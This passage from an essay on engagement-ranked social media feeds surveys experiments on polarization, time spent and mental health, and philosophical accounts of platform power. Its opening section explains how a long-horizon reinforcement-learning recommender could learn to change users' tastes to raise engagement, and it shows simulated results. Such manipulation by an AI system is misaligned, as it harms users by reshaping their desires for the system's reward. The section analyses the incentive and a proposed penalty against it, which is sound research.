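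### A system that gains by changing what people want

So far the feed has responded to desires Ruth already had. It might also change them, and then even her sincere endorsement would be less reassuring. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* why some systems would have an incentive to change users' desires.

A short-horizon system shows whatever the viewer is most likely to engage with now. X's published formula roughly does this, scoring each post by the viewer's predicted reactions to it. Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which series of actions earns the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta, among others, have worked on this method. If the reward is engagement over months, the system can earn more by showing items that get less engagement today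 but lead to more later.

A platform can earn more later by changing the viewer's tastes, because some tastes are more profitable than others. The platform may have far more videos that suit those tastes, or people with those tastes may react more strongly or behave more predictably.

Suppose that the app has enough good shipwreck videos to hold Ruth for ten minutes a day. Videos about celebrity feuds hold her for only two minutes at first, but after 20 days of them she would acquire the taste and watch for 20 minutes a day. Over 100 days the totals are

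Shipwrecks: 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes

Feuds: 20 × 2 + 80 × 20 = 1,640 minutes

A short-horizon system shows her shipwrecks because ten minutes of viewing is more than two, but a system trained on the 100-day total would learn to show her feuds. It would only have to find that this series of videos produces more viewing. Nobody would have to program it to change her tastes, and it wouldn't need a concept of taste.

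Carroll and colleagues put this in general terms. Their model treats engagement as the match, uₜ · xₜ, between Ruth's tastes at time t (uₜ) and the video she picks (xₜ). An ordinary system maximises the expected total of these matches, regardless of how her tastes were formed. If the system replaced all her interests and she then watched more, it would score better.

The proposed remedy adds two terms, so that the system maximises the expected total of

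uₜ · xₜ + a(u₀ · xₜ) + b(nₜ · xₜ)

Here u₀ stands for the tastes Ruth began with, and nₜ for those she would have developed if the app had shown her videos at random. The designer chooses the weights a and b. A video now earns full credit only if it suits Ruth's current tastes, her original tastes, and the tastes she would have developed without personalised recommendations.

If both weights are 1 and random videos would have left her tastes unchanged, the shipwrecks score 1,000 on each of the three terms, for a total of 3,000. The feuds score 1,640 for what she actually watches, plus 200 for each of the two added terms, because with her old tastes she would have watched them for only two minutes a day. Their total is 2,040, so the system keeps showing her shipwrecks. But if her acquired taste kept her watching for two hours a day, the feuds would score 10,040, and both weights would have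 to exceed 5.4 for the shipwrecks to win. The more viewing time the system can gain by changing someone's tastes, the larger the weights must be to prevent it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. The table gives average total engagement per user, valued first by the tastes users had at the time and then by the two comparison tastes.

| Tastes used to value the engagement | Short-horizon system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
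|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the things users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original tastes. The short-horizon system also shifted their tastes, though less. With the penalty, users chose things that suited their old tastes as well as their new ones. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which would be a significant loss for a company that sells advertising.

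These figures don't measure how often real feeds change people's tastes. The researchers designed the simulation to reveal the incentive by making users with certain tastes more predictable. In 2022, they wrote that no one had yet measured the extent of harmful preference shifts in practice. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) studies users who adjust how much they consume in response to what they are shown, but it too uses a mathematical model and numerical experiments, with no data from a platform.

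Deployed systems appear to learn about people from how they respond to an intervention. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report that late-night use rose by 14.75% when a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging users to go to sleep, and that the feed kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. But they think the system had discovered a taste that users already had, not created one. The objective of any long-horizon system that can affect users' tastes gives it an incentive to change them, but the evidence from Carroll and colleagues that a system would act on that incentive comes from a simulation.

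The penalty also has a philosophical weakness. Random recommendations are a strange model of how Ruth would develop if left alone, since they would mostly show her whatever people upload most. And if the feed introduced her to opera and she came to love it, both added terms would penalise the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts. On Frankfurt's account, we would want to know whether Ruth is glad to have acquired the taste, which neither comparison measures.

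### What can be said for the feed

Somebody or something has to choose what Ruth sees. Yeung cites a 2015 report that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so about 1,200 would go unseen however they were ordered. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, point out that modern recommenders grew out of filtering systems of the 1990s, and that the rapidly growing amount of material has only increased the need for filtering. A feed that finds the ten minutes of material Ruth would most enjoy is valuable to her.

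Showing the newest items first would still steer the viewer. Danaher recounts Thaler and Sunstein's argument that no way of presenting a choice is neutral. An employer who runs a pension plan must either enrol people unless they opt out or leave them out unless they opt in, and each default favours one outcome. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. If a friend posts once a week and a shop posts 20 times a day, 140 of their 141 posts that week come from the shop.

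This is a good answer to anyone who objects to steering as such, but it doesn't make all orderings equally acceptable. The pension default is meant to benefit the saver, but critics still complain that it works because people don't get round to choosing. Automatic playback works in much the same way, but it benefits the platform. A chronological feed is biased too, but it doesn't adapt to the times when Ruth is too tired to stop.

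Defenders also point out that newspapers and broadcasters have always selected what people see, and that they too want to keep their audience. A television series that ends each episode on a cliffhanger deliberately exploits curiosity. The comparison shows that selecting things to hold attention can't be wrong in itself. But the series' writers don't know Ruth, and they can't change the next scene when she starts to look away. Seth Lazar regards shaping what people see as a form of power in its own right.

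The best argument for the feed is that people come back. Ruth knows she lost two hours to the app yesterday evening, and she opens it again anyway. The legal scholar Eric Goldman similarly argued that nobody need worry about how search engines shape their results, because rivals would appear that served people better. Yeung replies that users can't detect what a search engine leaves out, and that a few powerful companies dominate the market. Her first point is weak in Ruth's case, since Ruth knows how much time she lost.

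Still, coming back shows only that one of Ruth's desires repeatedly outweighs the others. Smokers keep smoking too, including those who wish they could stop. Critics have no right to assume that Ruth regrets her evenings, and plenty of people who watch for two hours presumably enjoy it. But the platform can't tell from how often she returns whether she endorses spending her evenings this way.

It could find out more by letting Ruth decide in advance. If she can dismiss a reminder with a tap, she makes the decision at ten past ten, when the next video has already started. A limit that she sets in the morning, and that closes the feed, gives more weight to the plan she made when nothing was competing for her attention. Such controls have to be tested, because users can misjudge whether they work. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied,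 and other research in which people failed to notice large effects of controls that worked.

It is harder to know how to respect a viewer's choice when she asks for something that may hurt her. Stray and colleagues describe a system that can infer that a viewer has an eating disorder. They ask whether it should withhold dieting videos she wants to watch if research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Withholding them might protect her health, but the platform would be deciding for her based on a prediction, much as the lender does. This conflict doesn't arise when Ruth sets a limit for herself, and a platform that refuses to offer her one has a weak claim that her two hours were simply her choice.

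## How much do engagement rankings change what people think and do?

Ruth can notice that she has lost two hours, but she would find it much harder to tell whether the feed had changed her mood, her opinions or her feelings about people who vote differently. To find out, researchers give randomly chosen users a different feed and compare them with everyone else. They can't just compare people who picked different feeds, because those people differ in other ways too.

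Most of this research concerns American politics. Researchers usually measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. People rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Effects are often reported in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the group past about one in a hundred people.

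### The 2020 election experiments

The largest trials took place during the 2020 presidential election, when Meta worked with academics who had the final say over the analysis. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarization did not change significantly.

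In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a three-month experiment on 23,377 Facebook users to test whether echo chambers shape political attitudes. In the treatment group's feeds, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such content made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, but treated users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

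A finding of no measurable change does not rule out a small change. The chronological-feed trial could reliably detect an effect on affective polarization only if it was at least about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. The trial could therefore have missed an effect as large as the average year's growth. Its surveys also measured people after only about six weeks on average.

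During the experiment reported by Guess and colleagues (2023), which compared Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the algorithmic feed used in the comparison. The 2023 paper reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in that feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment, so the emergency changes may explain a good part of the difference. The comparison between the two figures is rough because the two groups defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't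 match exactly.

*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism as a letter in September 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*). The journal did not correct the paper, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions (Slashdot, *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. It doesn't show that attitudes would have changed if the trial had run in an ordinary month, but it does mean we can no longer assume the trial tested Facebook's ordinary feed.

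### What Twitter's ranking put in front of people

Researchers who don't work with a platform usually ask people to install a browser extension. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used one in February 2023 to collect two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten posts the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about every post, in random order.

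Posts selected by the engagement ranking were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (0.75 among political posts alone) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24. After reading one of these posts, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Across all topics, people liked the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking very slightly more than the newest posts (0.06), but they wanted its political posts less (0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking kept people on the platform longer. This counts against treating time on a platform as proof that users value what they see there.

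Asking users what they want would solve only part of the problem, though. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by how much each user had said they wanted them, the selection became less angry and less partisan. Most of the improvement came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome.

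In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They compared the values people said they held, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts were negatively correlated with people's own (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

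Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things they object to, and X's formula gave replies far more weight than likes. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes may cause the system to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues did not test this by experiment, and their data on what participants did after reading covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

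### Reordering hostile posts

An audit of this kind shows what a ranking selects but not whether the selection has lasting effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested this by changing people's feeds on X. In the summer of 2024, a group of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used a browser extension for ten days, and for the first three it changed nothing. After that, a language model scored every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

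In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of the treated group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The treated group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a second experiment with 529 people, the extension added such posts, and treated users became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first is compatible with a true effect from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the effects were about the same size in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused them.

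In a trial by Piccardi and colleagues, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when asked in their feed, and people shown more reported about 5 points more. The difference did not appear in a survey after the trial, so the effect probably passed quickly.

The longest of these trials, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), came out of a competition in which researchers proposed better ways to order a feed. The team tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own for six months around the 2024 election, on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Some of the algorithms promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or moved insults down, and another added news from reliable sources.

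Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own. Trust in other people rose a little. The algorithms had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. One algorithm, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening user experience.

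Although one trial found an effect and the other did not, these results are compatible with those from 2020. The chronological-feed trial could not reliably detect an effect as small as 0.027. The interventions also differed. Showing the newest posts first removed the ranking but kept any hostile posts from a user's friends, while the newer trials moved or replaced particular kinds of post.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

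The chronological-feed trial took the algorithm away from people who had mostly used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 4,965 American users of X, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed. They paid each participant to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

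| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people who began without it) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people who began with it) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events combined | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

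Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. It promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so someone who follows an activist because of the algorithm keeps seeing that activist's posts after turning it off. If this is right, Facebook's ranking could have shaped attitudes years before the 2020 trial, even though the trial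 found no change in them.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may react differently to political posts from people who kept the default, and adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics can't rule that out. The study also relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The effect was in a conservative direction on X in 2023, but another platform's ranking, or X's own after several changes to its formula, might push people the other way or not at all.

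The trial also shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on which outcomes it measures. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only affective polarization, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

### Time spent

The evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on a platform is causal, and firmer than the evidence about politics. In the 2020 trial, the chronological feed cut average time spent by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. When Australia's government moved in 2026 to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement declines with chronological feeds.

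Platforms may not lose much by changing what they rank for. The algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cut active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and added 19 seconds a day on X. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on Facebook when they ranked like-minded posts lower.

None of this shows that the extra time is bad for people, since they may be glad to have stayed.

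### Young people's mental health

All these trials studied adults. The two longest trials on X found no significant effect on well-being, and the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not last. These results can't settle how feeds affect a 13-year-old, who may care more about what her peers think of her and find it harder to stop scrolling.

Much of what people say about social media's effect on teenagers comes from surveys in which heavy users report more anxiety or depression. These surveys show a correlation. Heavy use may cause distress, distressed teenagers may turn to their phones, or trouble at home may cause both. Following the same teenagers over time helps show which came first, but something else could still be causing both.

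There is some causal evidence about social media as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for a month, and the participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. But leaving Facebook removed friends' photographs and messages along with the ranking. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times from 2004, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Their study is stronger than a survey because students did not choose when their college got access. However, engagement ranking can't explain the result, because Facebook had not yet introduced its news feed when it spread through the colleges.

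To isolate the effect of ranking on teenagers, researchers would have to give some an engagement-ranked feed and others the same posts in a different order, then follow both groups for months. They would also need to measure how the effect varies among users, not just its average. If a feed lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the harm to that 2% could be serious, but average well-being would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these trials to detect.

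### What trials on individuals miss

A trial that changes one person's feed doesn't change her friends' feeds. They keep reading and sharing what they did before, and some of it reaches her through her feed or in conversation. If the whole platform changed, her friends might also become calmer and share fewer hostile posts, which would affect her further. Comparing her with a control group can't measure this additional effect, because nearly all the people around her and around the control group still have the original feed.

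Such trials also barely change writers' incentives. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. Suppose a columnist's angry posts reach 50,000 readers and her calm ones reach 30,000. If a trial halves the reach of angry posts among the 20 of her readers who take part, each angry post loses at most ten views, and she keeps writing them. If the platform halved the reach of angry posts for everyone, hers would reach 25,000 readers, and she would reach more people by writing calm ones.

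Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to make their algorithms more effective. They also note that their extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They may well be right about the wider effects, but they did not measure them, and some could also make the algorithms less effective. Angry users might move to another platform, and writers might learn to express contempt in terms that a language model scores as constructive. A platform could test for such effects by changing the feed for everyone in some randomly chosen towns and for nobody in others. Friends tend to live near one another, so this would capture some of the effects that pass between friends, although nationally famous writers would still see little change in their audience.

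Ranking is unlikely to be the main cause of affective polarization in the United States, though it could still be adding to it. Affective polarization there was growing well before social media existed. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarization grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to use the internet. Several other countries where social media is widely used have not seen a similar rise in affective polarization.

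### Small effects on 100 million people

Suppose that a change in ranking raises the share of users who hold some opinion from 40% to 40.1%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 people.

Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so the example's scale is realistic. But in a trial with 5,000 people in each group, the expected number holding the opinion would be 2,000 in one group and 2,005 in the other, and chance alone would typically produce a difference about ten times as large. Researchers would need nearly 4 million people in each group to detect the effect reliably, and only the platform could run a trial that large.

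Even a perfect trial could not show whose opinions the ranking changed. The 100,000 is a net figure, so the ranking might have moved 600,000 people towards the opinion and 500,000 away from it. If it moved nobody away, about 40.1 million users hold the opinion, 100,000 of them because of the ranking. The chance that the ranking made the difference for any one of those 40.1 million is about one in 400.

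Larger effects don't solve this problem. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, 25.2% of those who switched to X's algorithm objected to the Trump investigations, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. On the same assumption, there is about a 22% chance that the algorithm changed the mind of any one objector who had switched. A court that asked whether the feed had more likely than not changed a particular objector's view would have to answer no in every case, even though the feed had changed some objectors' views.

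A viewer whose opinion shifted may not know that anything happened, whereas a refused loan applicant knows that the lender refused her and when. The viewer may not have been harmed either, since she could have changed her mind because she read a good argument.

A complaint that a feed harmed a particular viewer by changing their political attitudes will usually fail for lack of proof, even if the ranking changed many people's views. A complaint about harm to one person is more likely to succeed when the effect is large and leaves a record, such as years of compulsive use by a teenager. A jury has already found against Meta and YouTube in a case of that kind. When the effects are small but reach millions of people, the complaint has to concern the population as a whole, and it needs evidence from trials of the ranking itself. The platforms are best placed to run those trials and have the least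 reason to publish them.

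## Is shaping exposure a different kind of power from deciding?

If a ranking changes 100,000 opinions and nobody can tell whose, a single viewer can't show that it wronged her, but she can still object to a company having so much power over the public she belongs to. A lender also has power, but uses it on one applicant at a time. The same standards should apply to both, adjusted for the stakes, if these are the same kind of power, but if they differ in kind, standards developed for loan refusals may work poorly for feeds.

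### Power from outside and power from within

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Refusing a loan worsens the applicant's prospects and takes away an option. A feed can change a viewer's attitudes (what she believes and wants), and it affects an author's prospects by bringing readers to her work or keeping them away. The lender and the feed's operator therefore both have power over people, and the question is whether they use it in importantly different ways.

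Extrinsic power sets limits from outside and leaves people to deal with one another within them. A law against fraud, for example, restricts what traders may do but doesn't provide the means by which they communicate. Intermediary power belongs to whatever people interact through. Two strangers on X can reply to each other because X built a reply function, and X's ranking affects whether either sees the other. Adapting an image from the philosopher John Dewey, Lazar compares extrinsic power to the banks that govern a river's water, and intermediary power to the bonds that hold the water's molecules together.

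Lazar's central claim is that algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of a social structure with the control of an agent. A human go-between, such as Lazar's example of Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, can adapt to each person but can manage only a few relationships. Language and social norms shape nearly everyone's dealings, but nobody controls them and they change slowly. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to reduce the spread of polarising posts on Facebook, the ranking changed without users having to agree or even notice. Critics of a feed can also name the company that should change it, while critics of an unjust social structure often struggle to say who should do so.

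Lazar's category of intermediaries is useful, but it doesn't match the distinction between deciding and shaping exposure. He excludes the tools that judges consult about bail and parole, because they inform a decision without carrying communication between people. He also excludes models that flag children at risk of abuse. But he counts Uber as an intermediary, and he lists banning people among the powers intermediaries have. When Uber's software suspended a driver with low ratings, it compared one person with a cut-off and shut her out, much as a lender would. Conversely, a council that puts up a billboard changes what people see without mediating between people.

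### How new is this power?

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Renée Jørgensen (2023) commented on an earlier version of Lazar's argument. She agrees that platforms govern people but thinks he exaggerates the contrast with law. In his account, people can break a law and risk the penalty, whereas software can remove the option. Meta did this when it put a boundary around each avatar in its virtual world so that other users could not grope it.

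Jørgensen replies that law also removes options by omission. Well into the 1880s, under a doctrine called coverture, married women in the United States could not keep property in their own names. Nobody had to stop them, because the law treated a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person.

She distinguishes two sorts of option. A formally social option, such as marrying, standing for office or scoring a touchdown, exists only because a social practice creates it. Whoever controls the practice can withhold the option completely. A generic option, such as speaking or selling, has many uses, and it is hard to block some of them while allowing the rest. In 2022, for example, protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, and everyone understood them. Their supporters got past online filters with long posts repeating the words for "good" and "yes".

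Posting on X is a generic option, and any filter will miss some of the posts it is meant to catch. Appearing in strangers' feeds is a formally social option, which X can withdraw completely. Building a credit record is also formally social. Some American lenders gave women credit in their own names before 1974, when a law stopped the others from refusing because of sex. Jørgensen slightly overstates this when she says that women could not have such credit until then, but she is right that lenders and platforms both control options that exist only because they provide them.

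Speed and personalisation are most of what remains of Lazar's claim to novelty. A legislature can't rewrite marriage law every day, with a different version for each couple. Jørgensen herself accepts that automated censorship leaves fewer officials who might choose not to enforce a rule.

Lazar starts by asking who has the right to govern, while she starts by asking what options people must have to avoid oppression. She then demands a justification for anything that restricts those options, so the form of the restriction matters less. For example, a woman who wants to be a mechanic is no better off if an advertising system hides the vacancies than if a screening program rejects her applications.

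### Ends, procedure and authority

Lazar thinks all power over others needs justifying because it puts their liberty at risk, places some people above others, and can stop a community from running its own affairs. He thinks such power must serve the right ends, follow the right procedure, and be held by someone with proper authority.

A good result satisfies only one of these tests. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar gives the example of contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google and Apple adopted a design that protected privacy but could not support tracing by health officials. They may have struck the right balance, but he thinks the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

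Procedure requires that people know the rules, that whoever governs applies them consistently, and that those affected can challenge and resist them. Lazar points out that law provides some of this by accident. A legislature has to publish its laws because most work only if people know and obey them. Software can enforce a rule that nobody outside the company has read. For example, the code that X published in 2025 omitted the weights its feed used to rank posts.

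Lending and ranking differ most clearly in the authority they require. Lazar accepts that a person acting within her own domain needs no one's permission. A lender choosing whom to trust with its own money is fairly close to that, although discrimination law limits its choice. X ranks some users' posts for other users, which affects who gets an audience. Settling and enforcing a community's norms in this way amounts to governing it, and Lazar holds that the authority to govern must come from the people governed, through democratic procedures.

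This difference between running one's own affairs and governing other people's dealings seems deeper than any difference between a cut-off and a list. But it doesn't separate all decisions from all rankings. An employer that ranks its own applicants is running its own affairs, while a platform that bans a user is governing other people's dealings.

Lazar argues that the option to leave a platform does not justify how it governs, because people who leave are still affected by what it does to the society around them. Staying also shows little about whether users approve of it unless they have an acceptable alternative. And if a badly run platform could excuse itself by pointing to a well-run rival, it would benefit from the rival's good conduct without making the same effort.

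### What a fair distribution of attention would be

The test of ends must specify what the ends are, since a feed and a bank exist for different purposes. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar (2024) argues that freedom of expression can't specify them for a feed. A person can express herself alone, but communication requires someone to pay attention, and attention is scarce. Two platforms could permit the same speech and still send readers to different people. He proposes a theory of communicative justice to cover how platforms shape communication and distribute attention.

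The theory starts from individuals' interests in communication. People want others to acknowledge them and talk with them as equals, and communication also gives them knowledge, company, entertainment and the means to act together. Lazar adds a collective interest, which he calls civic robustness. A public sphere has it to the extent that people affected by some power can find one another, learn what is going on and hold the powerful to account. Nobody can enjoy this alone, because it depends on what other people know and whether they trust one another.

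Lazar draws on John Rawls's theory of justice, which requires fair equality of opportunity for jobs, to argue that speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience. Who gets attention may depend on talent and effort, but not on irrelevant characteristics such as race. Platforms should also take particular care not to serve audiences from marginalised groups worse than others. How platforms distribute burdens matters too, because leaving users to block their abusers makes victims do the work of policing abuse.

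Democratic governments would set the broad mandate but stay out of daily decisions about speech, since a state that controlled the feed could use it to silence its critics. One model is a public broadcaster such as the BBC, which has public duties and is independent of ministers. Another is a private platform that, because of changes in the law, no longer profits from surveillance and engagement.

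The theory gives little guidance on how to weigh these interests against one another. Suppose the video app could show Ruth either a film about a shipwreck or a report that would help residents hold their council to account. Lazar wants rankings to reflect what would best serve the community, and not only what suits the user now. Ruth could reasonably answer that her evening doesn't belong to the community. Her interest in entertainment counts, but the theory doesn't specify how much weight it should get against the community's interest in the report.

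The underlying problem, as MacInnes points out in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, is that collective self-determination and individual freedom often conflict. He adds that pressure to conform may come from ordinary users as well as from companies and states. Democratic authority doesn't remove that danger, because a majority might vote for a feed that buries unpopular people.

### Something has to come first

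One reason to treat rankings separately is that a platform cannot decline to rank, because any list it shows has to put something at the top. A lender, by contrast, can stop using its model and have staff read the files. Lazar compares the platform to an authority that chooses a community's language and can update it for everyone at once. Telling that authority not to interfere would be pointless, since until it chose a language, people could talk only within their immediate families.

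This makes it hard to say what a ranking has done to anyone. People complain that an algorithm amplifies some posts and suppresses others, but whether it has done so depends on the baseline. Suppose 6,000 people see a post. The platform has amplified it twelvefold compared with the average post there, which reaches 500 people, and 120-fold compared with the author's own website, where 50 people would have found it. But it has cut the post's audience by a quarter compared with a newest-first feed, which would have shown it to 8,000.

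Lazar avoids choosing a baseline by measuring amplification on a scale from zero, where the system leaves a post off every user's shortlist, to one, where it ranks the post first on all of them. The scale is a sensible way to describe what the system does, but it can't show that a post at 0.3 should have been at 0.5. To show that, we need a view about what the post's author or her readers were owed.

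A newest-first feed ignores what posts say, but a platform that adopts it has still chosen a rule with winners and losers, and has given up the chance to draw attention to anything important. Lazar grants that such a feed has some moral value, since the platform doesn't set itself up as a judge of what is good for people. Jørgensen thinks offline spaces also favour some people over others, since no park bench or pavement suits everybody equally. She also resists Lazar's suggestion that platforms endorse whatever they make possible. Twitter let people post text, and nobody could fairly read that as approval of every sentence. Ranking is a closer case, because a platform that sorts by predicted replies has chosen a rule under which furious posts do well, even though it hasn't endorsed the furious post at the top.

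Many decisions about people are as unavoidable as ranking. A judge has to release or detain a defendant, and universities had to fill their places in 2020 with or without an algorithm. But because ranking is unavoidable, a viewer can only ask for a different rule, not for a person to decide instead, as an applicant can.

### Many small effects

A ranking often has a small effect on each of many people. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar points out that someone who could shift every voter by a fraction of a percentage point would have very little power over any one of them, but could decide an election in an evenly divided country.

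In *Communicative Justice*, Lazar uses two imaginary cases to explain how such harms arise. A man is trapped in a tank, and each of 1,000 people has a button. In one version, each press has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding the tank and drowning him. If everyone presses, the chance that he drowns is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In the other version, each press adds a litre of water, and he drowns if the volume passes 700 litres. No single press makes the difference, but together they kill him. The online equivalents might be posts that each have a tiny chance of radicalising someone, or likes on an insult.

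The platform corresponds to the tank because it combines the separate acts into one harm. Lazar concludes that banning each contributor would be disproportionate, and that platforms should usually make such posts less visible instead. The platform's role in combining the acts also explains why it can bear more responsibility than any user, even when it wrote none of the posts.

Automated decisions can also spread small effects across many people. The company behind COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants for American courts, could affect thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another, though each defendant's score might change only slightly. Conversely, a feed can concentrate harm on one person, for example by sending a crowd of abusers to them. The number of people affected therefore doesn't reliably distinguish a ranking from a decision, but it does affect what evidence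 to look for. When many people are affected, statistical audits are more useful than individual appeals.

### A stream with nothing to appeal against

A refusal happens on a particular date and usually arrives in a letter, whereas a viewer receives thousands of rankings a year, none worth appealing on its own. This is a real practical difference, but lending decisions have also become harder to contest. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes how American lenders once practised redlining, marking out poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods where they would not lend. Anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern and organise against it. Credit scores replaced the map with a separate number for each borrower, which made collective protest harder. Some newer models use signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

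A credit score also changes continually, and a borrower may not learn that it has fallen until a lender turns her down. In that respect, a credit score is more like a feed than a refusal letter is.

Ranking also involves identifiable decisions, but people make them earlier, when they design or adjust the system. X changed its ranking weights on particular dates, and somebody approved each change. Lazar therefore wants platforms to explain their design choices in advance, including the alternatives they rejected, and wants outsiders to be able to examine the effects on the whole system. He would reserve individual appeals mainly for bans and suspensions. That seems the right division, but it leaves viewers in a weaker position than refused applicants, who can start an appeal themselves. A viewer depends on a regulator or researcher to start an audit.

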